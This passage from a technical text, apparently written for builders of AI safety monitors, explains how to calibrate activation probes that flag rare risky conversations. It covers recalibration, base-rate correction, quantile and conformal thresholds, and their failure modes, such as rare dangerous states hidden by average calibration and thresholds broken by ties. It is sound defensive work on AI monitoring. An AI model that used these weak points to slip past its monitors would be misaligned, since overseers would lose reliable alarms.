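A pooled score ranks conversations, but a reviewer who gets an alarm also needs to know how likely it is to be real. Calibration is the agreement between a probe's outputs and the truth among cases with the same output. A yes/no probe is calibrated if 20% of the conversations it scores at a probability of 0.2 are target cases, and likewise for every other probability. A graded probe is calibrated if conversations with a prediction of 50 have an average true risk of 50, and likewise for every other prediction. The unpenalized probe in the running example is calibrated in this sense, even though its predictions are too low on average for conversations whose true risk is high.

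A model can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a comparison of two models of cardiovascular risk on 2 million British patients. The models ranked patients about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776, but the second overestimated risk. At the usual threshold of a 20% risk, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the first would have selected 110. Doctors could have corrected this by raising the threshold, but only if they knew that the second model overestimated risk.

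### Measures of calibration

To draw a reliability curve, a developer groups cases by predicted probability and plots each group's share of target cases against its average prediction. For a calibrated probe, the points lie on the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the curve into one number:

ECE = Σ (cases in group / all cases) · |share of target cases − average prediction|

For high-risk uses, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) also describes maximum calibration error, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any group of predictions.

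The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where a target case counts as 1 and a harmless case as 0. It reflects both calibration and ranking. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an example. A language model is given equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and it solves 75% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones. Three hypothetical probes predict whether it will succeed.

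| Probe | Probability for easy and hard problems | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Overconfident | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| Accurate | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.188 |

The constant probe is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate easy problems from hard ones. The overconfident probe ranks problems as well as the accurate one, but its Brier score is no better than the constant probe's.

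When target cases are rare, a poor monitor can have an excellent ECE and Brier score. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are target cases. A probe that gives every conversation a probability of zero has an ECE and a Brier score of 0.001. Suppose another probe gives 50 conversations a probability of 0.5, but only 5 of them are target cases. These conversations make up most of its alarms, but the error adds only 0.0002 to its ECE because they are such a small part of the traffic. A Brier score therefore needs a baseline. Always predicting the base rate π gives a score of π(1 − π), and a probe's R² is the proportion by which it reduces that score.

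Two further numbers describe the kind of error. The developer fits a logistic regression to new cases, with the logarithm of the predicted odds as its only input:

ln(odds of being a target case) = α + β · ln(predicted odds)

A logistic probe's score is the logarithm of the predicted odds. The intercept α should be 0 and the slope β should be 1. A slope above 1 means the predictions are not extreme enough, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. If the slope is 1, a negative intercept means the predicted probabilities are too high overall.

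For a graded probe, the developer instead fits a straight line that predicts true values from the probe's predictions. Missing information leaves the line's slope at 1. If a penalty multiplies every prediction's distance from the mean by 0.7, the slope becomes 1/0.7, or 1.43, and conversations with a prediction of 41 have an average true risk of 50. *Development and validation of a proposed rule for estimating central venous pressure* found a slope of 1.35 for a rule that estimates blood pressure near the heart from the movement of a large vein, and the rule underestimated high pressures. The slope's precision is unclear because the printed confidence interval does not contain 1.35.

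A calibration slope of 1 does not guarantee calibration. Adding the same amount to every logistic score can make the probabilities very wrong without changing the slope. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, examined 40 papers that used the slope and found that 30 explicitly treated it as a measure of calibration. Van Calster and colleagues point out in *Calibration* that the reliability curve can bend away from the diagonal even when the intercept is near 0 and the slope is near 1.

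### What penalties do to the slope

Overfitting makes predictions too extreme, because the probe fits chance patterns in its training data. Coefficients 1.5 times their true size, as in the simulation by Sur and Candès, would by themselves give a calibration slope of about 0.67. A heavy penalty on the coefficients pushes the slope above 1.

In principle, a well-chosen penalty cancels the overfitting and brings the slope to 1. Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues (2020), in *Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance*, tested this in 60 simulated settings with 5 or 10 inputs. For each setting they drew 1,000 training sets, fitted logistic regressions with and without penalties, and calculated the slopes on a million new cases. The median slope was below 1 without a penalty and, in small samples, above 1 with a ridge penalty chosen by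 cross-validation. Both medians approached 1 as the training sets grew.

In most settings, the slopes also varied more between training sets with a penalty than without one. With five uncorrelated inputs and only 30 training examples, half of them target cases, the slope was typically wrong by a factor of about 9 with a ridge penalty and 3.5 without. With 500 examples, the factor was about 1.1 for both. Cross-validation also tended to apply the least shrinkage in the training sets that needed the most, probably because it chooses the penalty using the same unrepresentative examples that distorted the fit.

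The same paper gives a medical example in which shrinkage would have made calibration worse. A model for diagnosing ovarian cancer had a calibration slope of 1.09 on new patients without any shrinkage, even though its developers had selected its inputs from a pool that required 52 parameters. A standard formula would have multiplied its coefficients by 0.89 and raised the slope to 1.22. But the slope is uncertain because only 75 of the new patients had cancer.

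These simulations differ greatly from probes with thousands of inputs, and Van Calster and colleagues call for separate tests of such cases. Penalties can help in large models. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer image classifier with different amounts of weight decay, and its calibration kept improving as weight decay increased well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy. van de Wiel, Leday and colleagues (2025), in *Alternatives to default shrinkage methods can improve prediction accuracy, calibration, and coverage*, attribute much of the criticism of shrinkage to the use of a single cross-validated penalty. A developer therefore can't infer the slope from λ and has to measure it on held-out data.

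### Recalibrating the scores

If the slope or intercept is wrong, a developer can adjust the scores without retraining the probe. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, to labelled examples that the probe has not seen:

new probability = sigmoid(a · score + b)

Platt scaling replaces each score s with a·s + b, choosing a and b to minimize cross-entropy. An a above 1 spreads out scores that are too close to 0, and b shifts every score by the same amount. Temperature scaling fits only the temperature T and divides every score by it. It can correct scores that are too close to 0 or too far from it, but a score of 0 always gives a probability of 0.5, so it can't correct for a change in the base rate.

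Isotonic regression assumes only that the corrected probability never decreases as the probe score rises. It fits the step function that minimizes the squared error between the new probabilities and the labels. This flexibility is risky when target cases are rare. If the calibration set contains 20 target cases, the function has at most 20 steps above zero. If the highest-scoring example is a target case, every later conversation with at least that score gets a probability of 1. Conversations on the same step also get the same probability, so no threshold on that probability can separate them.

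Simple corrections often work best even with plenty of data. For an image classifier with 100 classes and 5,000 calibration images, Guo and colleagues reduced the expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3% with temperature scaling, but only to 5.0% with isotonic regression. They assume that the calibration examples come from the same distribution as the cases the model will be used on.

Sometimes scores rank cases well and are wrong only by a constant shift. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. The difference between its output scores for "yes" and "no" still ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. Adding a single constant to this difference, fitted on arguments with other logical structures,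 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

None of these methods adds information. *Local Calibration* (2021) describes them all as simple transformations of the original confidence, so two conversations with the same score still get the same probability. When *a* is positive, Platt scaling also keeps the cases in the same order, and if the operator converts the threshold too, the same cases raise an alarm as before.

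### Ridge probes in ten languages

Paganelli and colleagues measured how well probes' ranking and calibration hold when the language changes. Their ridge probes use a language model's activations at the end of a math problem to predict how often the model will solve it, so that each problem can be sent to a cheap model that is likely to succeed. They used 3,000 problems in English and in machine translations into nine other languages, and sampled five answers per problem from each of eight model configurations. They chose the penalty strength, between 10 and 100,000, by the Brier score on separate problems.

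The table gives averages over the eight configurations and the nine languages other than English. Every probe had 2,100 training prompts.

| Training prompts | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.697 | 0.095 | 0.171 |
| Ten languages, 210 prompts each | 0.724 | 0.038 | 0.154 |
| Only the language tested | 0.746 | 0.032 | 0.149 |

The English probes kept much of their ability to rank problems, but their ECE was about three times that of probes trained in the language tested. A change in base rates probably explains part of the error. One of the models, Qwen3-4B, solved 71.6% of the problems in English and 14.5% in Swahili.

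Recalibration helped only partly. For the router, Paganelli and colleagues trained a second set of probes to predict the success of all eight configurations from Qwen3-4B's activations. They applied Platt scaling to the English-trained probes, using one correction per configuration for all nine languages, which can't repair errors that differ between languages. The Brier score fell from 0.181 to 0.169, compared with 0.152 for probes trained on ten languages. The AUROC stayed at 0.684, and the ECE rose slightly for one configuration.

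Even so, recalibration raised the share of problems solved from 80.8% to 85.0% when the router was set to maximize successes. With the ten-language probes, it was 86.6%. The router compares probabilities from eight probes, so they must be on a common scale, as must the scores in a monitor that adds up several probes.

Same-language probes had an ECE of about 0.03, which shows that ridge probes can be well calibrated on average. However, Paganelli and colleagues do not report calibration slopes, and success was common in most of their data, so the results provide little evidence about rare states.

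### Correcting for the base rate

A probe trained on a balanced set gives probabilities that are right only where half of all conversations are target cases. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe the standard correction. If π is the base rate in real traffic and m is the share of target cases in the training set, then

corrected score = score − ln[((1 − π)/π) · (m/(1 − m))]

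For a balanced training set, the second fraction is 1. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the correction subtracts ln(9,999), or about 9.21, from every score. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. The correction divides these odds by 9,999, which reduces the probability to about 0.0009.

| Probability on balanced data | Base rate of 1 in 100 | Base rate of 1 in 1,000 | Base rate of 1 in 10,000 |
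|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% | 9.1% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

Shrinkage that barely changes probabilities on balanced data can change them greatly after this correction. Suppose a conversation's correct score on the balanced scale is 9.21, which is a probability of 0.9999. A penalty that multiplies scores by 0.7 lowers the score to 6.45 and the probability to 0.998. Correcting for a base rate of 1 in 10,000 subtracts 9.21 from each score, which gives probabilities of 50% for the correct score and 6% for the shrunken one. An alarm set at a corrected probability of 10% would therefore miss the conversation if it used the shrunken score. The developer should correct the slope before subtracting 9.21.

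The correction also assumes that both the target cases and the harmless cases in the training set resemble those in real traffic. King and Zeng warn against comparing liver cancer patients from a hospital with healthy people from the general population, because the two groups also differ in how readily they seek care. Safety datasets can also break this assumption by leaving out cases that occur in real traffic. McKenzie and colleagues removed conversations with middling stakes from their training set, and a formula based only on the two remaining classes can't account for those conversations.

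Alternatively, the developer can weight the training examples so that target cases count only as much as they would in real traffic. King and Zeng often prefer weighting when the model's form may be wrong. But at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, all 1,500 target cases in a balanced set of 3,000 would together have the weight of 0.3 examples, and a ridge penalty would far outweigh their influence on the fit unless the developer reduced it as well.

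Training on unselected traffic would make the correction unnecessary, but it creates another problem. King and Zeng show that logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events, even with thousands of examples. The harmless cases are so numerous that the fit locates the upper end of their scores accurately. The few target cases rarely include the lowest-scoring ones that exist, so the fit places the boundary between the classes too high. In a simplified model with one input whose coefficient is known, the error in the offset is about

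(m − 0.5) / (n · m(1 − m))

where n is the number of training examples. With 3 target cases among 3,000 examples, the offset is 0.17 too low and the predicted odds are about 15% too low. With 30 target cases, the odds are less than 2% too low. The error is small beside a base-rate shift of 9.21, and in a probe with thousands of inputs, overfitting or the penalty probably matters more. King and Zeng recommend collecting every available event and at most about two to five times as many non-events, then correcting for the base rate.

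### Why probabilities stay low

The share of alarms that are true depends on the base rate π, the detection rate D and the false-positive rate F:

share of true alarms = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a detection rate of 60%, and a false-positive rate of 1%, 0.6% of alarms are true. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% raises that share to 5.7%, and reducing it to 0.01% raises the share to 37.5%.

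In the running example, an alarm that triggers at a prediction of 50 or more catches about 59% of conversations with a true risk of at least 80, but only about 0.8% of its alarms are for such conversations. The average true risk across all alarms is 53, which matches the predictions. The probe is therefore calibrated, even though most of its alarms are for conversations with a true risk well below 80.

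A calibrated monitor of a rare state can rarely give a high probability, because its probabilities must average out to the base rate. If the base rate is 1 in 10,000, at most 1 in 5,000 conversations can have a probability of 50% or more, and the monitor reaches that limit only if all the remaining conversations have a probability of zero. In the running example, where the base rate is 32 in a million, the prediction implies a probability of at least 10% for about 6 conversations in a million, and of at least 50% for about 8 in a billion.

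Low probabilities can still justify an alarm. To minimize expected cost, the operator should raise an alarm when the probability reaches

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is a probability of about 0.1%. In the running example, this corresponds to a prediction of about 47. An operator who waits for a probability of 50% would miss nearly every target case, even with perfect calibration.

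### Errors that averages hide

A probe can be calibrated on average across all cases with the same prediction and still be badly wrong about a few of them. In the earlier ridge example, a state with three training examples had a true risk of 80 but a prediction of 24. Suppose this state occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, and the probe is otherwise calibrated, with the same spread of predictions as in the running example. About 3,500 of the ordinary conversations then have predictions between 23.5 and 24.5. Adding the 10 dangerous ones raises the group's average true risk by only 0.16 points, so the reliability curve looks almost perfect near 24 even though the probe understates the dangerous state's risk by 56 points.

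Recalibration can't fix this error because it would have to raise all 3,510 predictions together. The developer can detect the error only by testing the rare state separately, as with the damage to AUROC.

Errors at the top of the scale are easier to find, but finding them requires many target cases. In *Calibration*, Van Calster and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 200 events and 200 non-events for a precise reliability curve. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a random sample would need about 2 million conversations to contain 200 target cases. Reviewers can avoid most of this work by labelling a larger share of the high-scoring conversations. King and Zeng explain that selecting cases by outcome requires a correction that selecting them by a model's inputs does not. Selecting by probe score counts as selecting by inputs, because the score depends only on the probe's inputs. Reviewers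 still need to choose conversations at random within each range of scores, and to weight each range by its share of traffic when they calculate an overall average.

### Stretching predictions back

Brain-age research has dealt extensively with predictions that are too close to the average. Researchers train a model to predict healthy people's ages from brain scans, then treat the difference between predicted and actual age as a possible sign of disease. The models tend to overestimate young people's ages and underestimate old people's. Without a correction, older patients can seem to have unusually young brains.

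Suppose the average age is 50 and the model's predictions for healthy people follow the line 25 + 0.5 × age. Healthy 80-year-olds then have an average predicted age of 65. An 80-year-old patient with a predicted age of 70 seems to have a brain 10 years younger than normal, but the prediction is 5 years higher than expected at that age.

One correction subtracts the expected difference for each age, which gives this patient a gap of +5 years. Another inverts the line by subtracting 25 from the prediction and dividing by 0.5, which gives the patient a predicted age of 90 and a gap of +10 years.

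The main objection to the first correction is that it uses the actual age. If researchers measure accuracy after adding the correction to the predicted age, the result is misleading. A model that predicts 50 for everyone would appear perfect, because the correction would turn each 50 into the person's actual age. Researchers can still use the corrected gap to compare patients with healthy people of the same age. A safety monitor can't use this method because the true risk is unknown.

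A monitor could use the second correction, but its predictions would be much less accurate. In the running example, the correction doubles every prediction's distance from 20. Conversations with a true risk of 80 then have an average prediction of 80, as intended. But the mean squared error rises from 112.5 to 225, which is no better than predicting 20 for every conversation. The calibration slope falls from 1 to 0.5, so conversations with a stretched prediction of 80 have an average true risk of 50.

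Stretching improves calibration only when a penalty or another fault in the fit has made the slope greater than 1. If a penalty has shrunk the predictions by a factor of 0.7, dividing their distances from 20 by 0.7 restores the original predictions. Stretching them further to make up for missing information exaggerates the risk of the conversations that reviewers see, and it doesn't detect any that a lower threshold would miss.

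## Quantile methods for predictions and for thresholds

A developer can train a probe to predict a high percentile, or quantile, of the true risk instead of stretching its average predictions. For example, the probe could predict the level that 95% of conversations with similar activations stay below. This training requires graded labels. An operator can also use quantiles without changing the probe, by setting the alarm threshold at a high percentile of the scores that harmless conversations get. This requires only harmless examples.

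### Predicting a high percentile

Linear regression predicts averages because it minimizes squared errors. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, showed how a linear model can predict a chosen percentile with a different loss. For the percentile τ, written as 0.95 for the 95th, the loss on one example is

τ · (truth − prediction) if the truth is above the prediction

(1 − τ) · (prediction − truth) otherwise

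At τ = 0.95, each point of underprediction adds 0.95 to the loss and each point of overprediction adds 0.05. If the developer slightly raises the prediction for a large group of similar conversations, the loss falls by 0.95 per point for each conversation whose true risk is above the prediction and rises by 0.05 per point for each of the others. These changes cancel out when 5% of the group is above the prediction, so the loss is smallest when the prediction is the 95th percentile of the group's true risk.

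In the running example, conversations with an ordinary prediction of 50 have true risks that follow a bell curve around 50 with a standard deviation of 10.6. The 95th percentile of these risks is 1.645 standard deviations above 50, at about 67.

An alarm that sounds when the predicted 95th percentile reaches 80 is the same as one that sounds when the probability of a true risk of 80 or more reaches 5%. The developer can therefore choose the percentile by deciding how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. For a miss 1,000 times as bad, the earlier alarm threshold was a 0.1% probability, which corresponds to the 99.9th percentile. But percentiles this high are hard to estimate. Among 3,000 training conversations, only about three should have a true risk above their own 99.9th percentile, and the fit depends heavily on those three.

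A ridge penalty also shrinks percentile predictions. As λ grows, every prediction approaches the 95th percentile of all the training labels instead of their average. If the labels are distributed like the true risks in the running example, that percentile is about 45.

### When a percentile changes the ranking

In the running example, the errors have the same spread at every prediction, so the 95th percentile is always the ordinary prediction plus 17.4 points. Adding a constant does not change the ranking, so an alarm set at a 95th percentile of 80 flags the same conversations as one set at an ordinary prediction of 62.6. It catches about 5% of conversations with a true risk of 80, compared with 3 in 100,000 for an alarm set at an ordinary prediction of 80. The operator could have achieved the same improvement by lowering the threshold on the ordinary prediction.

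The upper limit therefore fails for about 95% of the conversations with a true risk of 80, although it holds for 95% of those with any given prediction. Grouping by true risk again selects the large positive errors.

Percentiles help when some predictions are much less certain than others. Suppose one conversation has a prediction of 50 with the usual error of 10.6 points, and another, in a language that was rare in training, has a prediction of 40 with a typical error of 25 points. The first has the higher prediction, but the second has the higher 95th percentile (81, compared with 67) and is more likely to have a true risk of 80 or more (1 in 18, compared with 1 in 430). Any threshold on the ordinary predictions that flags the second conversation also flags the first.

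A percentile probe helps mainly when the size of prediction errors can be predicted from the activations. A developer can check this by grouping held-out conversations by their predictions and by features such as language or length, then comparing the spread of errors across groups. If the spread is about the same in every group, a percentile probe adds little.

### Correcting the percentile with held-out data

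A predicted percentile can be wrong. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, used neural networks to predict the 5th and 95th percentiles on 11 regression datasets. The range between them should have contained 90% of the true values but contained 88.5% on average. Romano and colleagues also cite work in which the ranges predicted by such networks contained anywhere from the intended 95% of true values to well below 50%, depending on the settings.

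The correction uses conformal prediction, a family of methods that use errors on held-out examples to give guarantees about new ones. To set an upper limit on true risk, the developer fits the percentile model on part of the data and sets the rest aside for calibration. For each calibration conversation, the developer subtracts the predicted percentile from the true risk. With 999 such conversations and a 95% target, the correction is the 950th smallest difference. The developer adds it to every future prediction.

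The true risk of a new conversation then has at least a 95% chance of falling within the corrected limit, however poor the original model is. The guarantee requires the calibration and new conversations to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, as with random draws from the same traffic. It is also an average over all traffic, so the limit can hold for 95% of conversations while failing for every case of a rare dangerous state.

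The correction is the same for every prediction, so it matters only when the operator sets the threshold in the target's units, such as a risk of 80.

A simpler conformal method adds a fixed margin on either side of an ordinary prediction. *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates* (2026) points out that this implicitly assumes errors of constant spread. In the tests by Romano and colleagues, neural networks with a fixed margin needed ranges averaging 2.16 in length to cover 90% of cases, while corrected percentile predictions needed only 1.40. Uncertainty must therefore have varied considerably in those datasets, none of which involved language model activations.

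### Giving extreme examples more weight

Another option is to weight the squared error more heavily for riskier examples. The table compares the best possible outputs under four losses in the running example.

| Loss | Output where the ordinary prediction is 50 | Output where it is 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 50 | 80 |
| 95th-percentile loss | 67.4 | 97.4 |
| Squared error, with weights that double every 10 points of true risk | 57.8 | 87.8 |
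| Squared error, with ten times the weight at a true risk of 80 or more | 50.7 | 86.9 |

The doubling weights add 7.8 points to every prediction. The tenfold weight stretches the top of the scale and barely changes the middle. In this example, all four losses rank conversations identically, as does any weighting based only on the true risk, so they produce the same alarms after the operator resets the threshold.

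Weights can change the ranking when a ridge penalty has removed most of what the probe learned about a rare state. In the earlier example, a state with a true risk of 80 appeared in 3 of 3,000 training conversations, and a λ of 1,000 lowered its predicted risk to 24. If each of those three conversations counts 100 times, the prediction rises to 73, while the average prediction for conversations without the state rises only from 20 to about 21. The developer can base the weights on the labels, without knowing that the state exists.

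However, anything else the three texts have in common, such as a topic or a turn of phrase, also gets 100 times the weight. An activation with thousands of entries will contain many such coincidences. Weighting therefore reduces shrinkage but doesn't provide the variety that 300 different examples would. The operator also still has to set a threshold, because weighting doesn't control the false-positive rate. Neither does training for the low-false-positive region, which Gao tried in the work on alarm policies.

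### A threshold from ranked harmless scores

The obvious way to limit false alarms to 5% is to score a sample of harmless conversations and set the threshold so that 5% of them exceed it. The true false-positive rate will often be above 5%, if only slightly, because a sample percentile is about as likely to be too low as too high. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) tested this method on 1,000 simulated datasets with about 500 harmless cases each. The true rate exceeded 5% in about half of the datasets, and cross-validation did no better.

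Tong and colleagues instead choose a stricter rank. The operator sorts the scores of m harmless cases and sounds the alarm above the r-th highest. Let c be the unknown score that a share α of all harmless traffic exceeds. The true false-positive rate is above α only if the r-th highest score lies below c, which means that fewer than r of the m scores exceed c. The number that exceed c follows a binomial distribution, so

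probability that the false-positive rate exceeds α = P(Binomial(m, α) ≤ r − 1)

The operator uses the largest r that keeps this probability at or below a chosen δ, often 5%. The calculation makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution.

The strictest choice is r = 1, which puts the threshold at the highest harmless score. The formula then becomes (1 − α)ᵐ, the chance that none of the m scores exceeds c. Keeping it at or below δ requires

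m ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − α)

For a 5% false-positive rate at 95% confidence, this rule requires at least 59 independent harmless cases. A 1% rate requires 299, a 0.1% rate 2,995, and a 0.01% rate 29,956. Gao applies the rule to activation probes. If there are too few cases for any rank to qualify, the monitor abstains and never sounds an alarm. Gao does not count the resulting false-positive rate of zero as a success.

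The minimum sample is enough for a guarantee, but it gives a stricter threshold than necessary. The next table uses a 1% limit at 95% confidence. Its detection rates are based on the assumption that harmless and target scores are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that target scores average 2 points higher.

| Harmless cases | Threshold | Average false-positive rate | Detection at that rate |
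|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | highest score | 0.33% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 5th highest | 0.50% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 84th highest | 0.84% | 35% |

With a threshold at exactly 1%, detection would be 37%. Extra harmless data can raise detection from 24% to 37%, but raising it further requires a better probe. Like any threshold calculated from the scores, this one adjusts for uniform shrinkage but not for a change in ranking.

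The harmless cases must be separate from the data used to train the probe or choose its settings. They must also be independent of one another, so 1,000 prompts that a model wrote from 50 templates may provide little more information than 50 independent cases. In deployment, harmless conversations are plentiful, but confirming that they are harmless is difficult. Reviewers can limit this work by starting with the highest-scoring conversation in a random sample and working down until they have found r harmless ones. If they skip the review, any target cases in the sample can only raise the threshold, so the limit on false alarms still holds, but the monitor may miss more target cases.

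### Limits that hold on average

A weaker guarantee requires less data. Conformal risk control keeps the false-positive rate within its limit on average over possible calibration samples, although it may exceed the limit in many of them. The operator chooses the lowest threshold for which

(false alarms in the sample + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ α

The table gives the smallest number of harmless cases for each kind of guarantee.

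| Limit on the false-positive rate | On average | With 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

With 1,000 harmless cases and a 1% limit on false positives, conformal risk control sets the threshold at the 10th-highest score, which leaves about a 46% chance that the true rate exceeds 1%. The rule for 95% confidence sets it at the 5th-highest score, which lowers that chance to about 3%. Conformal risk control's guarantee holds on average, which may be enough for an operator who sets thresholds for many monitors and cares about their combined workload. An operator who sets a single threshold and keeps it for months has more reason to want the stricter rule.

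Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested both guarantees on monitors that check text while a language model is still writing it. At each step, a separate model estimates the probability that the output so far is safe, and the alarm sounds the first time this estimate falls below the threshold. On math problems answered by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B, both methods kept false alarms within their limits. The average guarantee allowed a less strict threshold, so it caught more wrong answers. On average, both methods raised the alarm about halfway through an answer.

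Schirmer and colleagues compared them with two versions of a more complex monitor, which learns from the whole history of scores. On the math problems, the more complex monitor caught more wrong answers, but much later. On Mistral-7B, one version exceeded its false-alarm limit when that limit was set to 5% and 10%. Its guarantee is strict in theory, but in practice it relies on estimated probabilities.

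The threshold rule can't make up for uninformative scores. The simple monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs on one dataset using a safety model trained for the task, but detection stayed below 80% on another dataset with a general-purpose safety model. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the separate model's scores on the math problems with Mistral-7B's own token probabilities, detection at a false-positive rate of about 30% fell from more than 90% to around 50%. A false-positive rate of 30% is far too high for a monitor that looks for rare cases.

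### What counts as one case

Schirmer and colleagues count a whole text as one case, however many steps it contains. If an agent retries the same task several times, a reviewer may handle all the attempts as one case. If each attempt has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 40.1% over ten independent attempts and 64.2% over twenty, by the calculation Gao uses for repeated checks.

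Attempts at the same task are rarely independent, because they share a prompt and often have similar activations. If the false alarm rate is 5% per attempt, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten attempts could be anywhere from 5%, if the false alarms always occur together, to 50%, if they never do. An operator therefore can't derive the rate per task from the rate per attempt alone.

The solution is to take the highest score in each harmless task and apply the ranking rule to these maxima. The rule then works however strongly the attempts within a task are related. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses this approach in a monitor for robots, taking the highest probe score from each successful episode. The sample size becomes the number of tasks, so ten attempts at each of 59 tasks give 590 scores but only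 59 cases, which is just enough for a 5% limit at 95% confidence.

The calibration tasks also need a realistic mix of lengths, because longer tasks have more chances of a false alarm. Even then, a threshold that meets a 5% false-alarm limit across all tasks could interrupt a large share of the long ones. The operator can set a separate threshold for each range of lengths, but each range then needs its own minimum number of harmless tasks.

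### Tied scores

Tied scores, such as those that rounding or isotonic regression creates, make it harder to get the false-positive rate close to its limit without exceeding it, because the rate jumps whenever the threshold passes a tied score.

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked two language models for the probability that each of about 40,000 emails was phishing. Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different values and GPT-4o gave 10. BERT, a smaller model that they trained for the task, gave 1,176.

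They set one threshold for a 1% false-positive rate from a percentile of validation scores. For another, they used 2,000 separate harmless emails and calculated, for each new email,

p = (1 + number of harmless scores at or above the new score) / (2,000 + 1)

The alarm sounds if p is 0.01 or less, which means that at most 19 of the 2,000 harmless emails score at least as high as the new one. This count includes ties, so ties can make the alarm sound too rarely but not too often.

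| Detector | False-positive rate and detection rate, ordinary percentile | False-positive rate and detection rate, p-value rule |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8%, 99.6% | 0.6%, 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0%, 93.8% | 0.8%, 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5%, 88.7% | 0.1%, 56.4% |

The p-value rule made little difference for BERT, whose scores had few ties. For Claude, the ordinary threshold produced four times as many false alarms as intended, probably because many harmless emails had exactly that score. The p-value rule also kept GPT-4o within its false-alarm limit, but the next available threshold was so strict that the detector missed almost half of the phishing and spam.

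Temperature scaling and isotonic regression gave Claude and GPT-4o exactly the same results as the ordinary percentile, because neither method can separate emails with tied scores. Finer scores helped. When Bista and colleagues let GPT-4o vary its answers at random and averaged three of them, it produced 105 different scores, and detection under the p-value rule rose to 73.2% with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. For a probe, the equivalent is to store scores at full precision and sound the alarm only when a score is strictly above the threshold. Gao's rule also requires a score strictly above the threshold, so that ties can't break the guarantee.

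All of these limits weaken when harmless traffic changes. For the average guarantee, Bista and colleagues show that if no event's probability differs by more than ε between the calibration cases and the new harmless traffic, the false-positive rate can rise from α to at most α + ε. If α is 0.1% and ε is one percentage point, false alarms could be 11 times as frequent as intended.

### Limits on missed cases

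The same methods can limit misses if the operator calibrates on target cases instead. Schirmer and colleagues did this for wrong math answers and kept the share of misses within its limit, but they had no control over false alarms. For rare dangers, the main obstacle is having too few examples. Guaranteeing at least 95% detection with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent target cases. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) discusses a medical dataset with only 31 patients who have mesothelioma, a rare cancer. The paper avoids the minimum by assuming a particular distribution for the data, so its guarantee depends on that assumption.

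An operator may want to limit both kinds of error at once. The robot study tests each candidate threshold with two exact binomial calculations, one for false alarms on successful episodes and one for failures that the monitor misses or flags too late. If no threshold passes both tests, the monitor abstains.

Such guarantees are harder to interpret when a procedure can abstain, meaning that it returns no threshold. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, studied thresholds for accepting a language model's reasoning without further checks. The guarantee is that the procedure returns a threshold that exceeds the error limit in at most a share δ of calibration samples, but samples in which it abstains count as successes. If it returns a threshold with probability P, the chance that a returned threshold exceeds the limit can be as high as δ/P. In one simulated setting, the procedure returned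 a threshold in only 0.4% of samples, and 69% of those thresholds exceeded the limit, although usually by a small margin.

This problem doesn't affect the basic ranking rule for false alarms, because whether the rule produces a threshold depends only on the number of harmless cases, not on their scores. The problem can arise when the operator also requires good detection, or collects new samples until a threshold passes.

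### Extrapolating beyond the sample

With 10,000 harmless conversations, an operator can't guarantee a false-positive rate of 0.01% at 95% confidence, but extreme value theory offers an estimate. For most common distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high level t approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, which has a scale σ and a shape ξ. The tail falls off exponentially when ξ is zero, is heavier when ξ is positive, and ends at a maximum score when ξ is negative.

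Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, use this to set alarm thresholds. They put t at the 98th percentile, fit σ and ξ to the scores above it, and calculate the threshold for a false-positive rate q:

threshold = t + (σ/ξ) · [(q·n/N)^(−ξ) − 1]

Here n is the number of scores and N is the number above t. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes t + σ·ln(N/(q·n)).

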